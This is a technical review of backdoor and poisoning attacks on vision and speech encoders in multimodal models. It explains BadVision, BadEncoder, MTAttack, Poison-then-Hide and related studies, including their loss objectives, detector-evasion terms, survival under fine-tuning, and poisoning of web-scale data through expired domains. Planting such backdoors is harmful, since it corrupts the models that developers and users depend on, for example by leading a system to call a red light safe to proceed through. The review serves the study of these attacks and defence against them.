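An encoder that nobody has tampered with can still pass its mistakes on to the models built on it. If it gives two visibly different photographs nearly the same embedding, a language model that relies on it has little chance of telling them apart. CLIP is prone to this because it learned from captions, which seldom mention details such as which way a dog is facing or how many windows a house has, so its training did little to make it record them. Text inside a picture can cause a different error. Captions often repeat words that appear in the image, such as those on a shop sign or book cover, so an encoder trained on them can learn to treat written words as evidence of what the picture shows. A wrong label on an object may then move the embedding towards the thing the label names. An attacker can exploit this with a handwritten label, without calculating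 a perturbation.

Hardening is unlikely to remove such errors. FARE trains a copy of the encoder to reproduce the original's embeddings of clean images, so two photographs that the original confuses will probably have similar embeddings in the copy too. Training the language model for longer cannot restore a detail that the embedding lacks. A developer can fine-tune the encoder on examples that depend on the missing detail, or add a second encoder that was trained differently. Comparing answers from several products is a poor check if they all use the same encoder, because they are likely to make the same mistake.

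## Backdoors planted in a vision encoder

An attacker who doesn't alter a public image encoder has to rely on weaknesses left by its training. Such attacks easily disrupt answers, but they steer them towards those for a chosen picture much less reliably, and many need a new calculation for every image. By fine-tuning the encoder, an attacker can instead plant a chosen weakness, making the encoder respond to one fixed trigger that works on any image. Anyone who has the trigger can then add it to a picture without further calculation or access to a model.

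Planting a backdoor has two disadvantages for the attacker. A developer has to install the altered encoder instead of the original, and anyone with a trustworthy copy of the original can detect the alteration by comparing the two files.

### BadEncoder's two aims

In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) planted backdoors in encoders used for image classification. In their scenario, a developer takes a public encoder and trains a small classifier to sort its embeddings into categories, such as types of traffic sign. The attacker does not tamper with the classifier or its training data. The attacker may be the encoder's provider, or someone who downloads a clean encoder, adds a backdoor and republishes it, for example on GitHub.

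The attack has two aims. Any image with the trigger should get an embedding like that of a reference image, such as a photograph of a truck, so that the classifier labels it "truck". All other images should keep their embeddings, so that the classifier stays accurate and the developer notices nothing. To achieve both aims, the attacker fine-tunes a copy of the encoder to minimise

L = L_effect + λ₁ · L_anchor + λ₂ · L_clean

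where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much weight the last two terms get. L_effect falls as the embeddings of triggered images become more similar to the reference image's embedding. L_clean falls as the altered encoder's embeddings of ordinary images become more similar to the original encoder's.

L_anchor keeps the reference image's embedding where the original encoder put it. Without this term, fine-tuning could move the embeddings of the triggered images and the reference image to a new shared location, where the classifier no longer labels them as a truck.

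Jia and colleagues tested the attack on small images, mostly with a white square in the corner as the trigger. The square covered about a tenth of the image, so a person would see it. Success rates ranged from 95.0% to 99.7%. With a clean encoder, the same square produced the target label in 1.7% to 46.1% of cases. The 46.1% came from a dataset of house numbers, where the target, the digit one, is also the most common answer. Accuracy on clean images mostly stayed within one percentage point of the original, but it rose by 8 to 11 points on the house numbers.

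Removing terms from the objective showed that the attack needs all three. In one test, the full attack succeeded 99.7% of the time, compared with 59.2% without L_anchor and 9.1% without L_clean. Removing L_clean also reduced accuracy on clean images from 76% to 50%. Preserving clean accuracy therefore helps the attack succeed, because if tampering damages the encoder, the classifier mislabels even the reference image, and triggered images that resemble it also get the wrong label.

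The attack depended heavily on the choice of reference image. Three photographs of trucks gave success rates of 99.7%, 11.6% and 0.2% when used separately, and 99.2% when used together. According to Jia and colleagues, the attack works if the finished classifier labels at least one reference image correctly. The attacker's other images mattered less. When the attacker fine-tuned the encoder on photographs of food, which were unrelated to its original training data, success rates were still between 84.8% and 98.2%.

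### How BadVision fits the trigger to the encoder

A multimodal system is harder to attack than a classifier. A classifier only needs to output the wrong category, so a triggered embedding can differ from the reference in many ways and still work. To make a language model describe a particular picture, the attacker has to reproduce that picture's objects, colours and background. LLaVA-1.5's language model also receives 576 vectors for each image, and the attacker has to control all of them.

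Liu and Zhang's BadVision adapts the idea to multimodal systems. The attacker knows nothing about the final system, and the images used for fine-tuning don't have to come from the encoder's training data. Liu and Zhang used 5,000 everyday photographs from PASCAL VOC, a public collection.

With a fixed trigger such as BadEncoder's white square, fine-tuning has to create the link between trigger and target from nothing. Liu and Zhang argue that this requires large changes to the weights, which make the backdoor easier to detect. BadVision therefore starts by fitting the trigger to the encoder. The attacker leaves the original encoder f₀ frozen and searches for a faint pattern Δ that solves

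maximise over Δ: the average over images x of cos( f₀(x + Δ), f₀(x_target) ), with |Δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

This is a targeted, universal version of the encoder-only attack. With ε at 8/255, the trigger is hard to see. It moves embeddings only part of the way to the target, so the attacker then fixes the trigger and fine-tunes the encoder to move them the rest of the way. Ideally, the attacker would optimise the trigger and the encoder together, since the best choice of each depends on the other. Liu and Zhang found that problem too difficult to solve exactly, so they optimised the trigger first and then the encoder.

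Liu and Zhang's tests support this order. Their appendix reports that fine-tuning without trigger fitting raised the average similarity between triggered images and the target to 0.658, compared with 0.809 with fitting. With fitting, the embeddings of clean images also stayed slightly closer to their originals, at 0.971 instead of 0.955. Because these figures describe embeddings, they are only indirect evidence that the weights changed less.

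#### The three loss terms

The fine-tuning stage minimises

L = L_e + λ₁ · L_u + λ₂ · L_f

L_e, the effectiveness term, pulls the embeddings of triggered images towards the embedding that the original encoder gives the target picture. Because the original encoder is frozen, that target embedding stays fixed during training, so BadVision doesn't need BadEncoder's anchor term. L_u, the utility term, keeps clean images at their original embeddings, as L_clean does in BadEncoder.

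The trigger-focus term, L_f, counters a side effect of training the encoder to give every triggered image the same embedding. Other faint patterns, unrelated to the trigger, also start to make the embeddings of different images more alike, and a detector can search for such patterns. During fine-tuning, BadVision repeatedly runs a similar search for a decoy pattern δ that makes the altered encoder's embeddings as alike as possible, while penalising any resemblance between δ and the real trigger. It then trains the altered encoder to give images with the decoy the same embeddings as the original encoder would.

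The method resembles hardening encoders against adversarial perturbations, which also alternates between finding a harmful pattern and training against it. Hardening tries to make the pattern harmless, whereas BadVision only has to make the altered encoder respond to the decoy as the original does, so that its sensitivity no longer reveals the backdoor. With this term added, the encoder evaded the detector that Liu and Zhang tried.

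### Results in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4

Liu and Zhang altered LLaVA-1.5's CLIP encoder and MiniGPT-4's EVA encoder. They compared BadVision with a version of BadEncoder and with a universal perturbation used against the unaltered encoder. For a fair comparison, they limited the perturbation to 8/255, as in BadVision, and sized BadEncoder's white square to change the image by the same total amount.

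The test used 10,000 images from five collections, and the table gives the range across them. "Clean similarity" measures how similar the altered encoder's embeddings of ordinary images are to the original's.

| Encoder and attack | Similarity to target | Clean similarity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no attack | 0.28–0.30 | – | – |
| CLIP, universal perturbation | 0.52–0.63 | encoder unchanged | 10–53% |
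| CLIP, BadEncoder | 0.58–0.59 | 0.54–0.56 | 0–4% |
| CLIP, BadVision | 0.85–0.86 | 0.95 | 100% |
| EVA, no attack | 0.49–0.51 | – | – |
| EVA, universal perturbation | 0.53–0.55 | encoder unchanged | 0–3% |
| EVA, BadEncoder | 0.72 | 0.85–0.88 | 99–100% |
| EVA, BadVision | 0.76–0.77 | 0.85–0.88 | 98–99% |

With BadVision's encoder, LLaVA-1.5 described photographs of a boat, an aeroplane and a martial arts class normally. When the trigger was added, it described each photograph as a painting of a smiling woman, possibly the Mona Lisa, in a museum.

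#### What altering the encoder adds

The universal perturbation is the best baseline for measuring what an attacker gains by altering the encoder, because it is as faint as the backdoor trigger and has the same target. Altering CLIP raised the success rate to 100%, from between 10% and 53%. Altering EVA raised it from almost zero to almost 100%.

The gap could be smaller against a stronger perturbation. Liu and Zhang adapted their baseline from a method that normally calculates a separate perturbation for each image. Xu, Dai and colleagues reported up to 80% targeted success with a universal perturbation from one public CLIP model, although they tested different systems. An attacker may therefore succeed more often without tampering with the encoder than this comparison suggests. Still, altering the encoder gave consistent results across all five collections, while the baseline perturbation's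 success rate varied fivefold.

BadEncoder failed with CLIP for a different reason. It damaged the encoder so badly that LLaVA could no longer describe ordinary photographs. LLaVA's caption score on COCO images without the trigger fell from 91.2 to 3.5, which a developer would notice in the first test. Liu and Zhang suspect that CLIP has too little capacity to learn BadEncoder's backdoor and keep its normal abilities. With EVA, BadEncoder worked as well as BadVision, so BadVision's advantage there is that its backdoor is better concealed.

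High similarity to the target does not guarantee success. BadEncoder brought CLIP's embeddings closer to the target than the universal perturbation did on four of the five collections, yet it succeeded less often on all of them. The language model probably could no longer interpret the embeddings BadEncoder produced.

#### Clean performance

A useful backdoor must leave ordinary answers nearly unchanged. According to the paper's text, LLaVA-1.5's scores on clean images fell by an average of 1.4 points across eight benchmarks, but the figures in its results table give an average of about 1.8. Almost all of the drop was in captioning, where scores fell by an average of 4.4 points on three benchmarks. The average drop on the other five, which test question answering about images, was only 0.2 points.

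A developer could easily miss a loss of this size. The clean LLaVA-1.5 scored 91.2 on COCO captions in this study and 115.5 in the study by Mei and colleagues, so differences in test procedure can change the score more than the backdoor does. To notice the loss, the developer would have to test the altered encoder and a trusted original in exactly the same way, but a developer who had a trusted original could use that instead.

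#### Answers when the trigger is present

The trigger reduced LLaVA's caption score on COCO from 91.2 to 1.6. Liu and Zhang report an average relative error of 77.6% over the eight benchmarks, but averaging the relative drops in their table gives about 86%. The paper does not explain the difference.

LLaVA still answered about 35% of questions correctly on two general benchmarks, GQA and VQAv2. Much of this was guesswork, since more than a third of the questions had only two possible answers and LLaVA got 54% of those right, close to chance. It answered only 14.7% of open-ended questions correctly. On three tests that ask whether a given object is in the picture, its scores fell from between 84 and 87 to 1.2, meaning it hardly ever confirmed an object that was present.

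MiniGPT-4's scores fell less, by about 45% on average. Its captions were almost as badly affected as LLaVA's, but it answered only 27% to 32% of the general questions correctly before the attack, so that accuracy had less room to fall.

Because the trigger replaces the content of the whole picture, the system's answers can stay consistent through a conversation. In one example from Liu and Zhang, the input showed vehicles stopped at a red light and the target was a quiet, tree-lined road. The clean system advised the driver to slow down and wait. The system with the altered encoder said that the driver could keep going, and then that it was safe to turn left. This single example was not a test of a driving system, but it shows why a coherent false description can be more dangerous than an obvious failure.

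Liu and Zhang also built an untargeted version, which pushes triggered embeddings away from their correct values and from one another. It took two hours to make, compared with eight for the targeted one. LLaVA's accuracy on VQAv2 fell from 78.5% to 0.5% when the trigger was present. On clean images, it fell by 0.9 points, while scores on the other four benchmarks rose by 0.1 to 4.4 points. With the trigger, LLaVA's answers were often meaningless, such as "The word or phrase", so a user would probably notice a problem. If a robot or vehicle acts on such answers automatically, there might be no one to notice in time.

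### Backdoors planted in the whole system

In most other research on backdoors in multimodal systems, the attacker poisons a later stage, when a developer trains the system to follow instructions about images. *MTAttack* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adds doctored examples to the training data of MiniGPT-v2, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. Its attacker studies the encoder to design the triggers but cannot control the training process.

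Each trigger moves images into its own region of the embedding space, away from ordinary images and those with other triggers. The region doesn't have to resemble the target. During training, the system learns from the doctored examples to output the attacker's chosen content for embeddings in that region. With four triggers planted at once, each produced its own target in an average of 95.6% to 99.4% of cases.

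BadVision alters the encoder so that it represents an image containing the trigger as a different picture, which any suitable language model can already describe. MTAttack's trigger works only in the system trained on the doctored examples, so a developer who attaches the same public encoder to a different language model doesn't inherit the backdoor unless the attacker poisons that system separately.

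Liu and Zhang compared BadVision's backdoored encoder with ImgTrojan, a method that poisons the training of the whole system. ImgTrojan succeeded in 86.3% of cases on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5. They had to repeat the attack for the 13-billion-parameter version, where it succeeded in 65.7% of cases. BadVision's encoder succeeded in 100% of cases on both versions without further training. BadVision altered 0.6 billion parameters instead of 7.1 billion and needed 27 gigabytes of memory instead of 38, but the initial attack took eight hours instead of one and a half.

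Both versions of LLaVA were designed around the same frozen CLIP encoder, which helps explain why the backdoor transferred to the larger one. The transfer shows that the backdoor doesn't depend on one particular language model, but there is little reason to expect the trigger to work on a system with a different encoder.

Backdoors planted through instruction data can also depend on the style of the training images. In *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors by training the layers of OpenFlamingo that join image and text. They redrew the training pictures in a different style with an image generator, then tested the triggers on ordinary photographs from COCO. A small patch used as the trigger succeeded in 7.7% of cases after training on expressionist pictures and 14.3% after training on realist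 ones, but a picture blended faintly over the whole image succeeded in at least 98%.

Liang and colleagues conclude that the system had not learned to separate the patch from the style of the pictures around it. BadVision has not been tested as rigorously. Its fine-tuning and test images were nearly all everyday photographs, so the results don't show how the trigger would work on scanned documents, medical images or satellite pictures.

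A multimodal system can contain a backdoor even if its vision encoder is clean. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) considers customers who pay a company to fine-tune a system but cannot watch the training. The encoder stays frozen, so inspecting its weights would not reveal a backdoor introduced during fine-tuning. *Under the Skin* (2026) describes an attack on a language model that already has a backdoor triggered by text. The attacker works backwards through an unaltered image encoder to find an image whose embedding matches that of the text trigger. That image can then activate the language model's backdoor.

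### How far the results reach

BadVision's 100% success rate is the share of captions that contained the target's main concept, such as a cat lying on a carpet. The captions did not have to mention the right colours or background, although controlling such details was one of the attack's aims. Some, but not all, of MiniGPT-4's captions described the cat as having a collar or a toy in its paw. The rate shows that the attacker can reliably replace the subject of a picture, but it doesn't measure how much of the target's detail the system reproduces.

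The two test systems, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, are also old. Both date from 2023 and keep their encoders frozen, whereas recent systems such as Qwen3-VL train theirs further. Liu and Zhang fine-tuned their altered encoder on clean images and found that the backdoor mostly survived, but they did not build a newer system on that encoder. BadVision's attacker would also not know which intermediate layers of the encoder feed Qwen3-VL's language model.

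The whole-system attacks suggest that results on LLaVA-1.5 may not carry over to other systems. In tests by Wang and colleagues, using the same image collection and a single target, the blended trigger succeeded 99.8% of the time on LLaVA-1.5 but only 27.0% on Qwen2.5-VL. MTAttack reached 93.6% on Qwen2.5-VL in the same test, so the newer system was not immune, and an attack that works poorly on it may only need redesigning.

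Another group, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), reproduced BadVision's main result in *BackdoorIDS*, with a 99% success rate on COCO images against LLaVA-1.5 with its CLIP encoder. This makes an error in the original experiment unlikely, but the replication used the same encoder and system. There appears to be no published test of BadVision on SigLIP 2 or another recent encoder. Research has also continued on other encoder backdoors, such as one described in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) that becomes active when a developer fine-tunes the encoder.

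Ordinary image processing may be the biggest practical obstacle to the attack. BadVision's trigger consists of small changes spread across the whole picture, and Liu and Zhang acknowledge that resizing or compressing the image can destroy it. They leave this problem unsolved. Websites and messaging services often process images this way, so the trigger may not survive if an attacker posts a picture online and waits for a system to collect it. An attacker who sends the image file straight to the system avoids this problem.

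Huang, Li and colleagues tested much stronger processing as a defence. One method adds noise to every picture and then uses an image generator to remove it. This reduced BadVision's success rate from 99% to 44%, but it also lowered the caption score on clean pictures from 85.3 to 67.6. Another method, which also rebuilds the picture with an image generator, left the success rate at 82%. A faint trigger can therefore sometimes survive heavy processing.

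Attackers can also design backdoors to withstand image processing. Wang and colleagues included blurring, random cropping and JPEG compression when they designed MTAttack's triggers, and success rates on LLaVA-1.5 stayed between 95% and 97% under each. They also applied the same processing to the training pictures, which an attacker who alters only the encoder could not do in someone else's system. *DSBA* (2026) is closer to BadVision's situation. It describes a backdoor that an image encoder's own provider plants, designed partly to resist cropping and colour changes.

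## Whether a planted backdoor survives further training

After downloading an encoder, a developer usually trains other parts around it, and sometimes the encoder too. If the attacker altered only the encoder, this training uses clean data, which contains no triggers. The backdoor may fade or go unused because nothing in the training reinforces the system's response to the trigger, but the system is also never directly trained to ignore it.

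### A speech system poisoned one part at a time

In October 2025, Fortier and colleagues published a study of a speech language model that transcribed speech and reported the speaker's emotion, gender and age. The model combined the WavLM encoder, a three-layer connector and TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. The researchers froze TinyLlama's weights and trained LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that change its behaviour.

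The trigger was a brief typewriter click, about as loud as the speech. The researchers mixed it into 5% of the training recordings for the attack on transcription and 7.5% for each of the other attacks. For those recordings, they replaced the correct answer with the attacker's: "This is a malicious sentence", the emotion "angry", the gender "female" or the age 25. A single click was enough for every task except transcription, where it affected only the nearby words, so the researchers repeated it through the whole recording.

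When all three parts learned from poisoned data, the click succeeded in 93.7% to 99.2% of cases, depending on the task. The researchers then trained only some of the parts on poisoned data and took the others, frozen, from a clean system.

| Parts trained on poisoned data | Success, transcription | Success, emotion |
|---|---|---|
| encoder, connector and language model | 99.2% | 93.7% |
| connector and language model | 91.0% | 91.0% |
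| encoder and language model | 98.7% | 96.3% |
| encoder and connector | 97.2% | 84.0% |
| encoder only | 95.9% | 90.1% |
| connector only | 59.0% | 85.3% |
| language model only | 0.0% | 57.1% |

Only the encoder could carry both backdoors reliably by itself. Poisoning it barely affected clean performance, with a word error rate of 2.4% (2.5% for an untampered system) and emotion accuracy of 62.2% (61.2% untampered). A clean encoder did not protect the system, because its embeddings still contained the click and the later parts could learn to respond to it.

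In the encoder-only test, the connector and language model were already trained before the attack. The result therefore applies to an attacker who puts an altered encoder into a finished system. It doesn't show what happens when a developer downloads the altered encoder and then trains the other parts.

### The same encoder with newly trained parts

Fortier and colleagues also tested that order, freezing a poisoned encoder and training the connector and language model on clean data. The transcription backdoor's success rate fell to 0%. The gender and age backdoors also failed, although the paper gives no figures for them. The emotion backdoor still succeeded in 63.5% of cases.

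In the same test, the emotion backdoor succeeded in only 19.1% of cases when the connector was poisoned instead of the encoder, and in 17.2% when the language model was poisoned. A system choosing at random among the six emotions would answer "angry" about 17% of the time, so these backdoors had probably stopped working. The poisoned encoder's 63.5% is far above that level, but it comes from a small test set, with recordings from only about nine of the 91 actors.

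The reused encoder came from the attack in which all three parts were trained together on poisoned data, not from the encoder-only test. In that attack, the encoder only had to mark the click in some way that its own connector and language model could learn to recognise. In the encoder-only test, it had to produce embeddings that clean parts would already interpret as the malicious sentence. Nobody has tried training new parts around the encoder from that test, and its backdoor might be harder to erase.

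### Where the backdoor disappeared

To find where the backdoors failed, Fortier and colleagues compared the embeddings of 100 test recordings per task with and without the click. The click made almost no difference in an untampered system, but in the poisoned encoder it reduced the average cosine similarity between the two embeddings to 0.62 for transcription and to between 0.77 and 0.87 for the other tasks.

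For transcription, gender and age, the versions of each recording with and without the click were again almost identical after the newly trained connector, so the connector had removed the click's effect. For emotion, the similarity recovered only to 0.93, and the remaining difference was enough to change most answers. The size of the original shift did not predict whether the backdoor survived, as transcription had the largest shift but lost its backdoor entirely.

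Fortier and colleagues suggest that clean training erases a backdoor when the attacker's answer strongly conflicts with the correct one. A recording has one correct transcript, and the attacker's transcript, "This is a malicious sentence", is nothing like it. The emotion in a recording is less clear-cut. An untampered system identified it correctly only 61.2% of the time, and the same recording might plausibly sound fearful or angry, so the attacker's answer may survive clean training.

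The age backdoor failed, which fits this explanation less well. Age is also hard to judge from a voice, and the untampered system was wrong by about five years on average, so 25 would be a plausible answer for many speakers. The scoring may be part of the reason for the failure, because it counted only an answer of exactly 25. If the click moved estimates towards 25 without reaching it, the test would still have recorded a failure.

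The emotion backdoor may also have survived partly because the new connector was trained on a smaller amount of clean data. The emotion recordings consist of 12 sentences read by 91 actors, whereas the transcription system learned from about 360 hours of audiobooks. Training on equal amounts of data for each task would separate this effect from the effect of the task itself.

### BadVision after fine-tuning

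By contrast, the BadVision backdoor, which makes an image encoder represent any triggered picture as one chosen picture, largely survived further training. Liu and Zhang fine-tuned their backdoored CLIP encoder for three passes over 30,000 clean photographs from Flickr. The backdoor still succeeded in 94.7% of cases on COCO, 94.0% on GQA and 93.8% on VQAv2, down from 100% before. The average similarity between triggered pictures and the chosen picture fell from 0.85 to 0.79.

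This shows that the backdoor can survive some changes to the encoder's own weights. Liu and Zhang do not describe the training objective or how far the weights moved. A developer who adapts an encoder to larger images, as the makers of Qwen3-VL and Keye-VL did, may change the weights much more than they did.

The test also did not cover the usual way of building a multimodal system, in which a developer trains a new connector around the downloaded encoder. LLaVA-1.5's connector had been trained on embeddings from the original CLIP encoder. Liu and Zhang replaced that encoder with the backdoored one, and neither the main paper nor its supplement describes retraining the connector on it. The backdoor's transfer to the larger LLaVA model seems to have worked the same way, by swapping the encoder in a finished system.

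The speech and image results are compatible because Fortier and colleagues froze the encoder and trained everything after it, while Liu and Zhang trained the encoder and apparently left everything after it unchanged.

### A backdoor that removes the content

An attacker who only wants a system to fail has an easier task. Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026), in *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, planted backdoors in HuBERT and WavLM without knowing what developers would use them for. Whenever the audio contains a trigger, such as a siren or a barking dog, the altered encoder replaces its description of the speech with a fixed list of numbers, which removes most information about the words and the speaker, whatever the task.

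They trained systems for nine tasks on the altered HuBERT, using clean data. Transcription used 10 hours of labelled speech. The table gives results for four of the tasks.

| Task and measure | Clean encoder, siren | Backdoored encoder, no siren | Backdoored encoder, siren |
|---|---|---|---|
| transcription, word error rate | 14.4% | 11.4% | 98.4% |
| recognising keywords, accuracy | 93.3% | 94.3% | 28.0% |
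| identifying the speaker, accuracy | 79.1% | 76.9% | 0.7% |
| recognising emotion, accuracy | 61.2% | 61.3% | 34.7% |

The siren did little harm to systems with a clean encoder, so the backdoor caused nearly all of the damage. The backdoor also worked when the sounds were played aloud. With one loudspeaker playing the speech and another playing the siren, each a metre from the microphone, the backdoored system's word error rate was 82.7%, compared with 24.8% for the clean system.

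The backdoor's effect depended on which encoder layer the attacker corrupted. Some of the systems read only the encoder's last layer, while others combined information from all its layers. When Yun and colleagues corrupted only the last layer, transcription still failed, but speaker identification remained 74.3% accurate because it could use the undamaged earlier layers. Corrupting the fourth layer disabled both, since every later layer depends on it. A multimodal system that reads several layers, as Qwen3-VL does, might withstand a backdoor planted late in the encoder better than one planted early.

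Extensive fine-tuning largely removed the backdoor. Yun and colleagues trained the whole transcription system, including the encoder, for 80,000 updates instead of the usual 25,000. With at least 80 hours of labelled speech, the word error rate on triggered recordings fell below 20%. This took nearly 13 times as long as ordinary training. Using twice as much audio to plant the backdoor preserved some of its effect when the developer had up to 60 hours of speech, but not more.

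The study shows that a backdoor can survive clean training of everything after the encoder, even on tasks the attacker did not anticipate. The attacker could make the systems fail but not choose their answers. These systems had no language model, so the study doesn't directly test a multimodal system.

### Backdoors that customisation activates

Some attackers design backdoors that the developer's own training switches on. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such attack on image classifiers that developers adapt through visual prompt learning. Help Net Security reported on it in June 2026 in *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*.

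Visual prompt learning leaves the classifier frozen. The developer adds a border of adjustable pixels to every picture and trains those pixels until the classifier can do a new task. The classifier still outputs its original labels, so the developer needs a label mapping that assigns new meanings to some of them. For example, the label for one kind of fish might now mean "automobile".

To plant the backdoor, the attacker alternates between two steps. In the first, they learn a border, as the developer will later do. In the second, they keep that border fixed and fine-tune the classifier to give a chosen answer whenever a bordered picture also contains a small white square. They also train on ordinary pictures during the second step, so that the classifier remains accurate on both its old task and the new one.

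The trigger succeeded in 96.9% to 99.2% of cases when ResNet50, a common image classifier, had been adapted to classify everyday objects, house numbers or satellite pictures. The developer learned a new border each time and did not have to use the attacker's. On one classifier, the attack worked in 97.3% of cases when the developer used a small patch of pixels instead of a border.

According to Yang and colleagues, the white square has no effect until the developer adds a learned border. Without the border, the square produced the attacker's answer in 0.10% of cases, the same rate as in a clean classifier. However, some of their evidence for dormancy is inconsistent. They report that the smaller classifier, ResNet18, misclassified 30.62% of pictures containing the square both before and after the attack, but also that the backdoored ResNet18 misclassified about 34% of pictures without the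 square. Adding the square is unlikely to make the classifier more accurate, so one of these figures may be wrong.

#### What the attacker must know

The attacker needs to know a good deal about the later task. In the main tests, the attacker and the developer used non-overlapping sets of pictures from the same collection. The attacker also had access to the classifier's original training data and knew the label mapping. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the attack may work less well if the developer chooses a different mapping, but they argue that an inexperienced customer would probably follow the provider's instructions.

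The attacker does not need the developer's own data. When the attacker used STL-10, a different collection of similar objects, the trigger succeeded in 97.6% of cases and accuracy on clean pictures stayed at about 54%. With photographs of faces labelled by gender, the trigger succeeded in 79.3% of cases, but accuracy on the developer's ten kinds of object fell to 11.5%, which is little better than guessing and which a developer would notice in the first test. Help Net Security reports no known use of the attack on deployed systems.

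BadBone does not apply directly to an encoder that a developer connects to a language model. The multimodal system doesn't use the classifier's output labels, so the attacker has no label mapping to exploit. Yang and colleagues leave a version for CLIP's image encoder to future work.

#### Activation by fine-tuning the whole encoder

*Poison-then-Hide* describes an attack on developers who fine-tune every layer of an image encoder. The attacker simulates this fine-tuning several times and looks for a faint trigger that will work on the resulting models. The attacker then trains the encoder on both the developer's likely task and the backdoor. Finally, the attacker trains the encoder to stop responding to the trigger, then releases it.

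Fine-tuning a whole encoder can erase one backdoor and activate another. In one test, the trigger's success rate rose from 0.01% to 87% after a developer fine-tuned the released encoder on clean aerial photographs in 45 categories. An older attack, Latent Backdoor, relied on the developer freezing some layers. Its success rate fell from 99% to 0% when the developer trained all the layers.

Here too, the attacker must predict the developer's task. An attacker who prepared with one collection of aerial photographs could still attack a developer who used another, changing 87.5% of eligible answers to "parking lot" in a ResNet-50 encoder and 48.9% in CLIP. When the attacker prepared with photographs of house numbers, the success rate was 45.2% if the developer also used house numbers but 0.04% if the developer used handwritten digits, even though the ten possible answers were the same.

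One experiment supports part of Fortier and colleagues' explanation. The developer's clean data contained varying shares of the pictures that the attacker had used to plant the backdoor, without the trigger and with their correct labels. With none of these pictures, the trigger succeeded in 99.7% of cases. With three quarters of them, it succeeded in 7%, and with all of them it never succeeded. Results between these points varied widely from run to run.

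Training a model on the correct answers for the attacker's own examples can therefore erase a backdoor. Fortier and colleagues probably did this too, because their clean training appears to have used the original recordings they had used to make the poisoned ones. A real developer would seldom have the attacker's recordings, so the 0% result for transcription may overstate how well clean training works. The comparison is imperfect because the image study trained the encoder, while the speech study froze it.

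Backdoors in encoders for computer code can also survive fine-tuning. *Training on Clean Data but Getting Backdoored Models!* reports an average attack success rate of 91.6% for poisoned encoders fine-tuned on clean data for three software tasks.

### A possible explanation

The results are consistent with each other if whether a backdoor survives depends on how its trigger changes the embedding. This is an inference from the studies, and none of them tested it.

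BadVision gives a triggered picture nearly the same embedding as a natural one. Let f′ be the backdoored encoder, Δ the trigger and x_target the attacker's chosen picture. The attack aims for

f′(x + Δ) ≈ f′(x_target)

If the embeddings of the triggered picture and the target picture are close enough, the system answers both alike, whichever connector and language model the developer trains. Clean training teaches the system to describe natural pictures, including ones like the target, and the backdoor relies on that ability. If the encoder stays unchanged, training can remove the backdoor only by making the system worse at describing the target or by teaching it to use the small difference that remains between the two embeddings. An average similarity of 0.85 leaves some room for the latter.

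In the speech system, the encoder could use a private signal instead. If t is the click and u is the change it causes, then

f′(x + t) ≈ f′(x) + u

During joint training with the encoder, the original connector and language model learned to interpret u as "This is a malicious sentence". A new connector trained on clean recordings never receives u, so nothing in its training links u to that sentence. The original speech is still largely present in f′(x), so the new connector can use it and discard the rest. The measurements taken after the connector are consistent with this explanation.

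The emotion backdoor may have survived because u happened to resemble the difference between calm and angry speech, which a new connector must learn in order to recognise emotion. By the same reasoning, the gender backdoor could have survived too, since a connector must learn how female voices differ from male ones, but it failed. Perhaps the encoder responded to the gender backdoor's click with a signal unlike the one it produces for a real female voice. When Fortier and colleagues grouped similar embeddings, they could separate the clicked recordings from genuine examples in all four tasks, so none of the backdoors fully imitated natural speech.

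The attack by Yun and colleagues uses a private signal, a fixed list of numbers that doesn't imitate any natural sound, yet clean training did not make it harmless. This is because the trigger removes the speech from the embedding, so the new parts have nothing else to use. A private signal is probably easy to ignore only when the embedding still contains the original content.

#### An experiment that would test it

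A direct test would compare two poisoned speech encoders that have the same click as a trigger and the same target sentence. The first would give clicked recordings the embedding of a real recording of that sentence. The second would learn a private signal together with its connector and language model. Researchers would then train a new connector and language model for each encoder on speech that includes none of the attacker's recordings. If the explanation is right, the first backdoor should survive and the second should largely disappear. If both disappear, imitating a real recording does little to protect a backdoor from this kind of training.

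Fortier and colleagues could run a less demanding first test with an encoder they already have, the one from their encoder-only attack. That encoder had to work with clean parts, so its embeddings are probably closer to natural speech than those of the encoder they reused. They could freeze it, train new parts around it and check whether the transcription success rate stays above zero.

For images, researchers could repeat both stages of LLaVA-1.5's training with BadVision's backdoored encoder, which would take about a day. They should test the trigger after the connector is trained and again after the language model is trained, then repeat the experiment while also fine-tuning the encoder. Training the same system with the original CLIP encoder would show how often the trigger works without a backdoor.

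## How a compromised encoder can reach a developer

A backdoored encoder does no harm until a developer builds on it. An attacker can poison the data that the encoder learns from, republish an altered copy of its weights, hide the backdoor in code that comes with the weights, or interfere with how developers find and install files. Researchers have demonstrated the first three methods in experiments. Criminals already attack the distribution of ordinary software, though usually to break into the computers of people who install it.

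### Poisoned training data

An attacker can poison an encoder's training data by controlling only a few of the images or captions that its maker collects from the web. The developer sees nothing unusual, because the poisoned encoder is the maker's genuine release.

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, showed that an attacker can compromise an encoder by planting very few training examples. They trained CLIP-type encoders on Conceptual Captions (CC3M), a collection of 3 million captioned images from the web. In their simplest attack, the attacker chooses one photograph and a false label, such as "basketball", and plants copies of the photograph in the training data with different captions that mention basketball. With three planted copies, the model chose the false label from 1,000 possible labels about 40% of the time.

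The captions have to differ because CLIP trains a text encoder together with the image encoder. If every copy of the photograph had the same caption, training could reduce the mismatch by moving the caption's embedding and leave the image encoder unchanged. With many different captions, moving the photograph's embedding is simpler, which is what the attacker wants.

To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds a small checkerboard patch to many different images and gives them all captions about the target. With 300 such images, or 0.01% of the collection, the patch produced the target label about half the time. The same share of CLIP's 400 million training pairs would be about 40,000 images.

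#### Buying a place in the dataset

An attacker also has to get those images into the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a cheap way to do this. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and everyone who trains on them downloads the images again. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, which anyone can buy and use to put different images at the old addresses.

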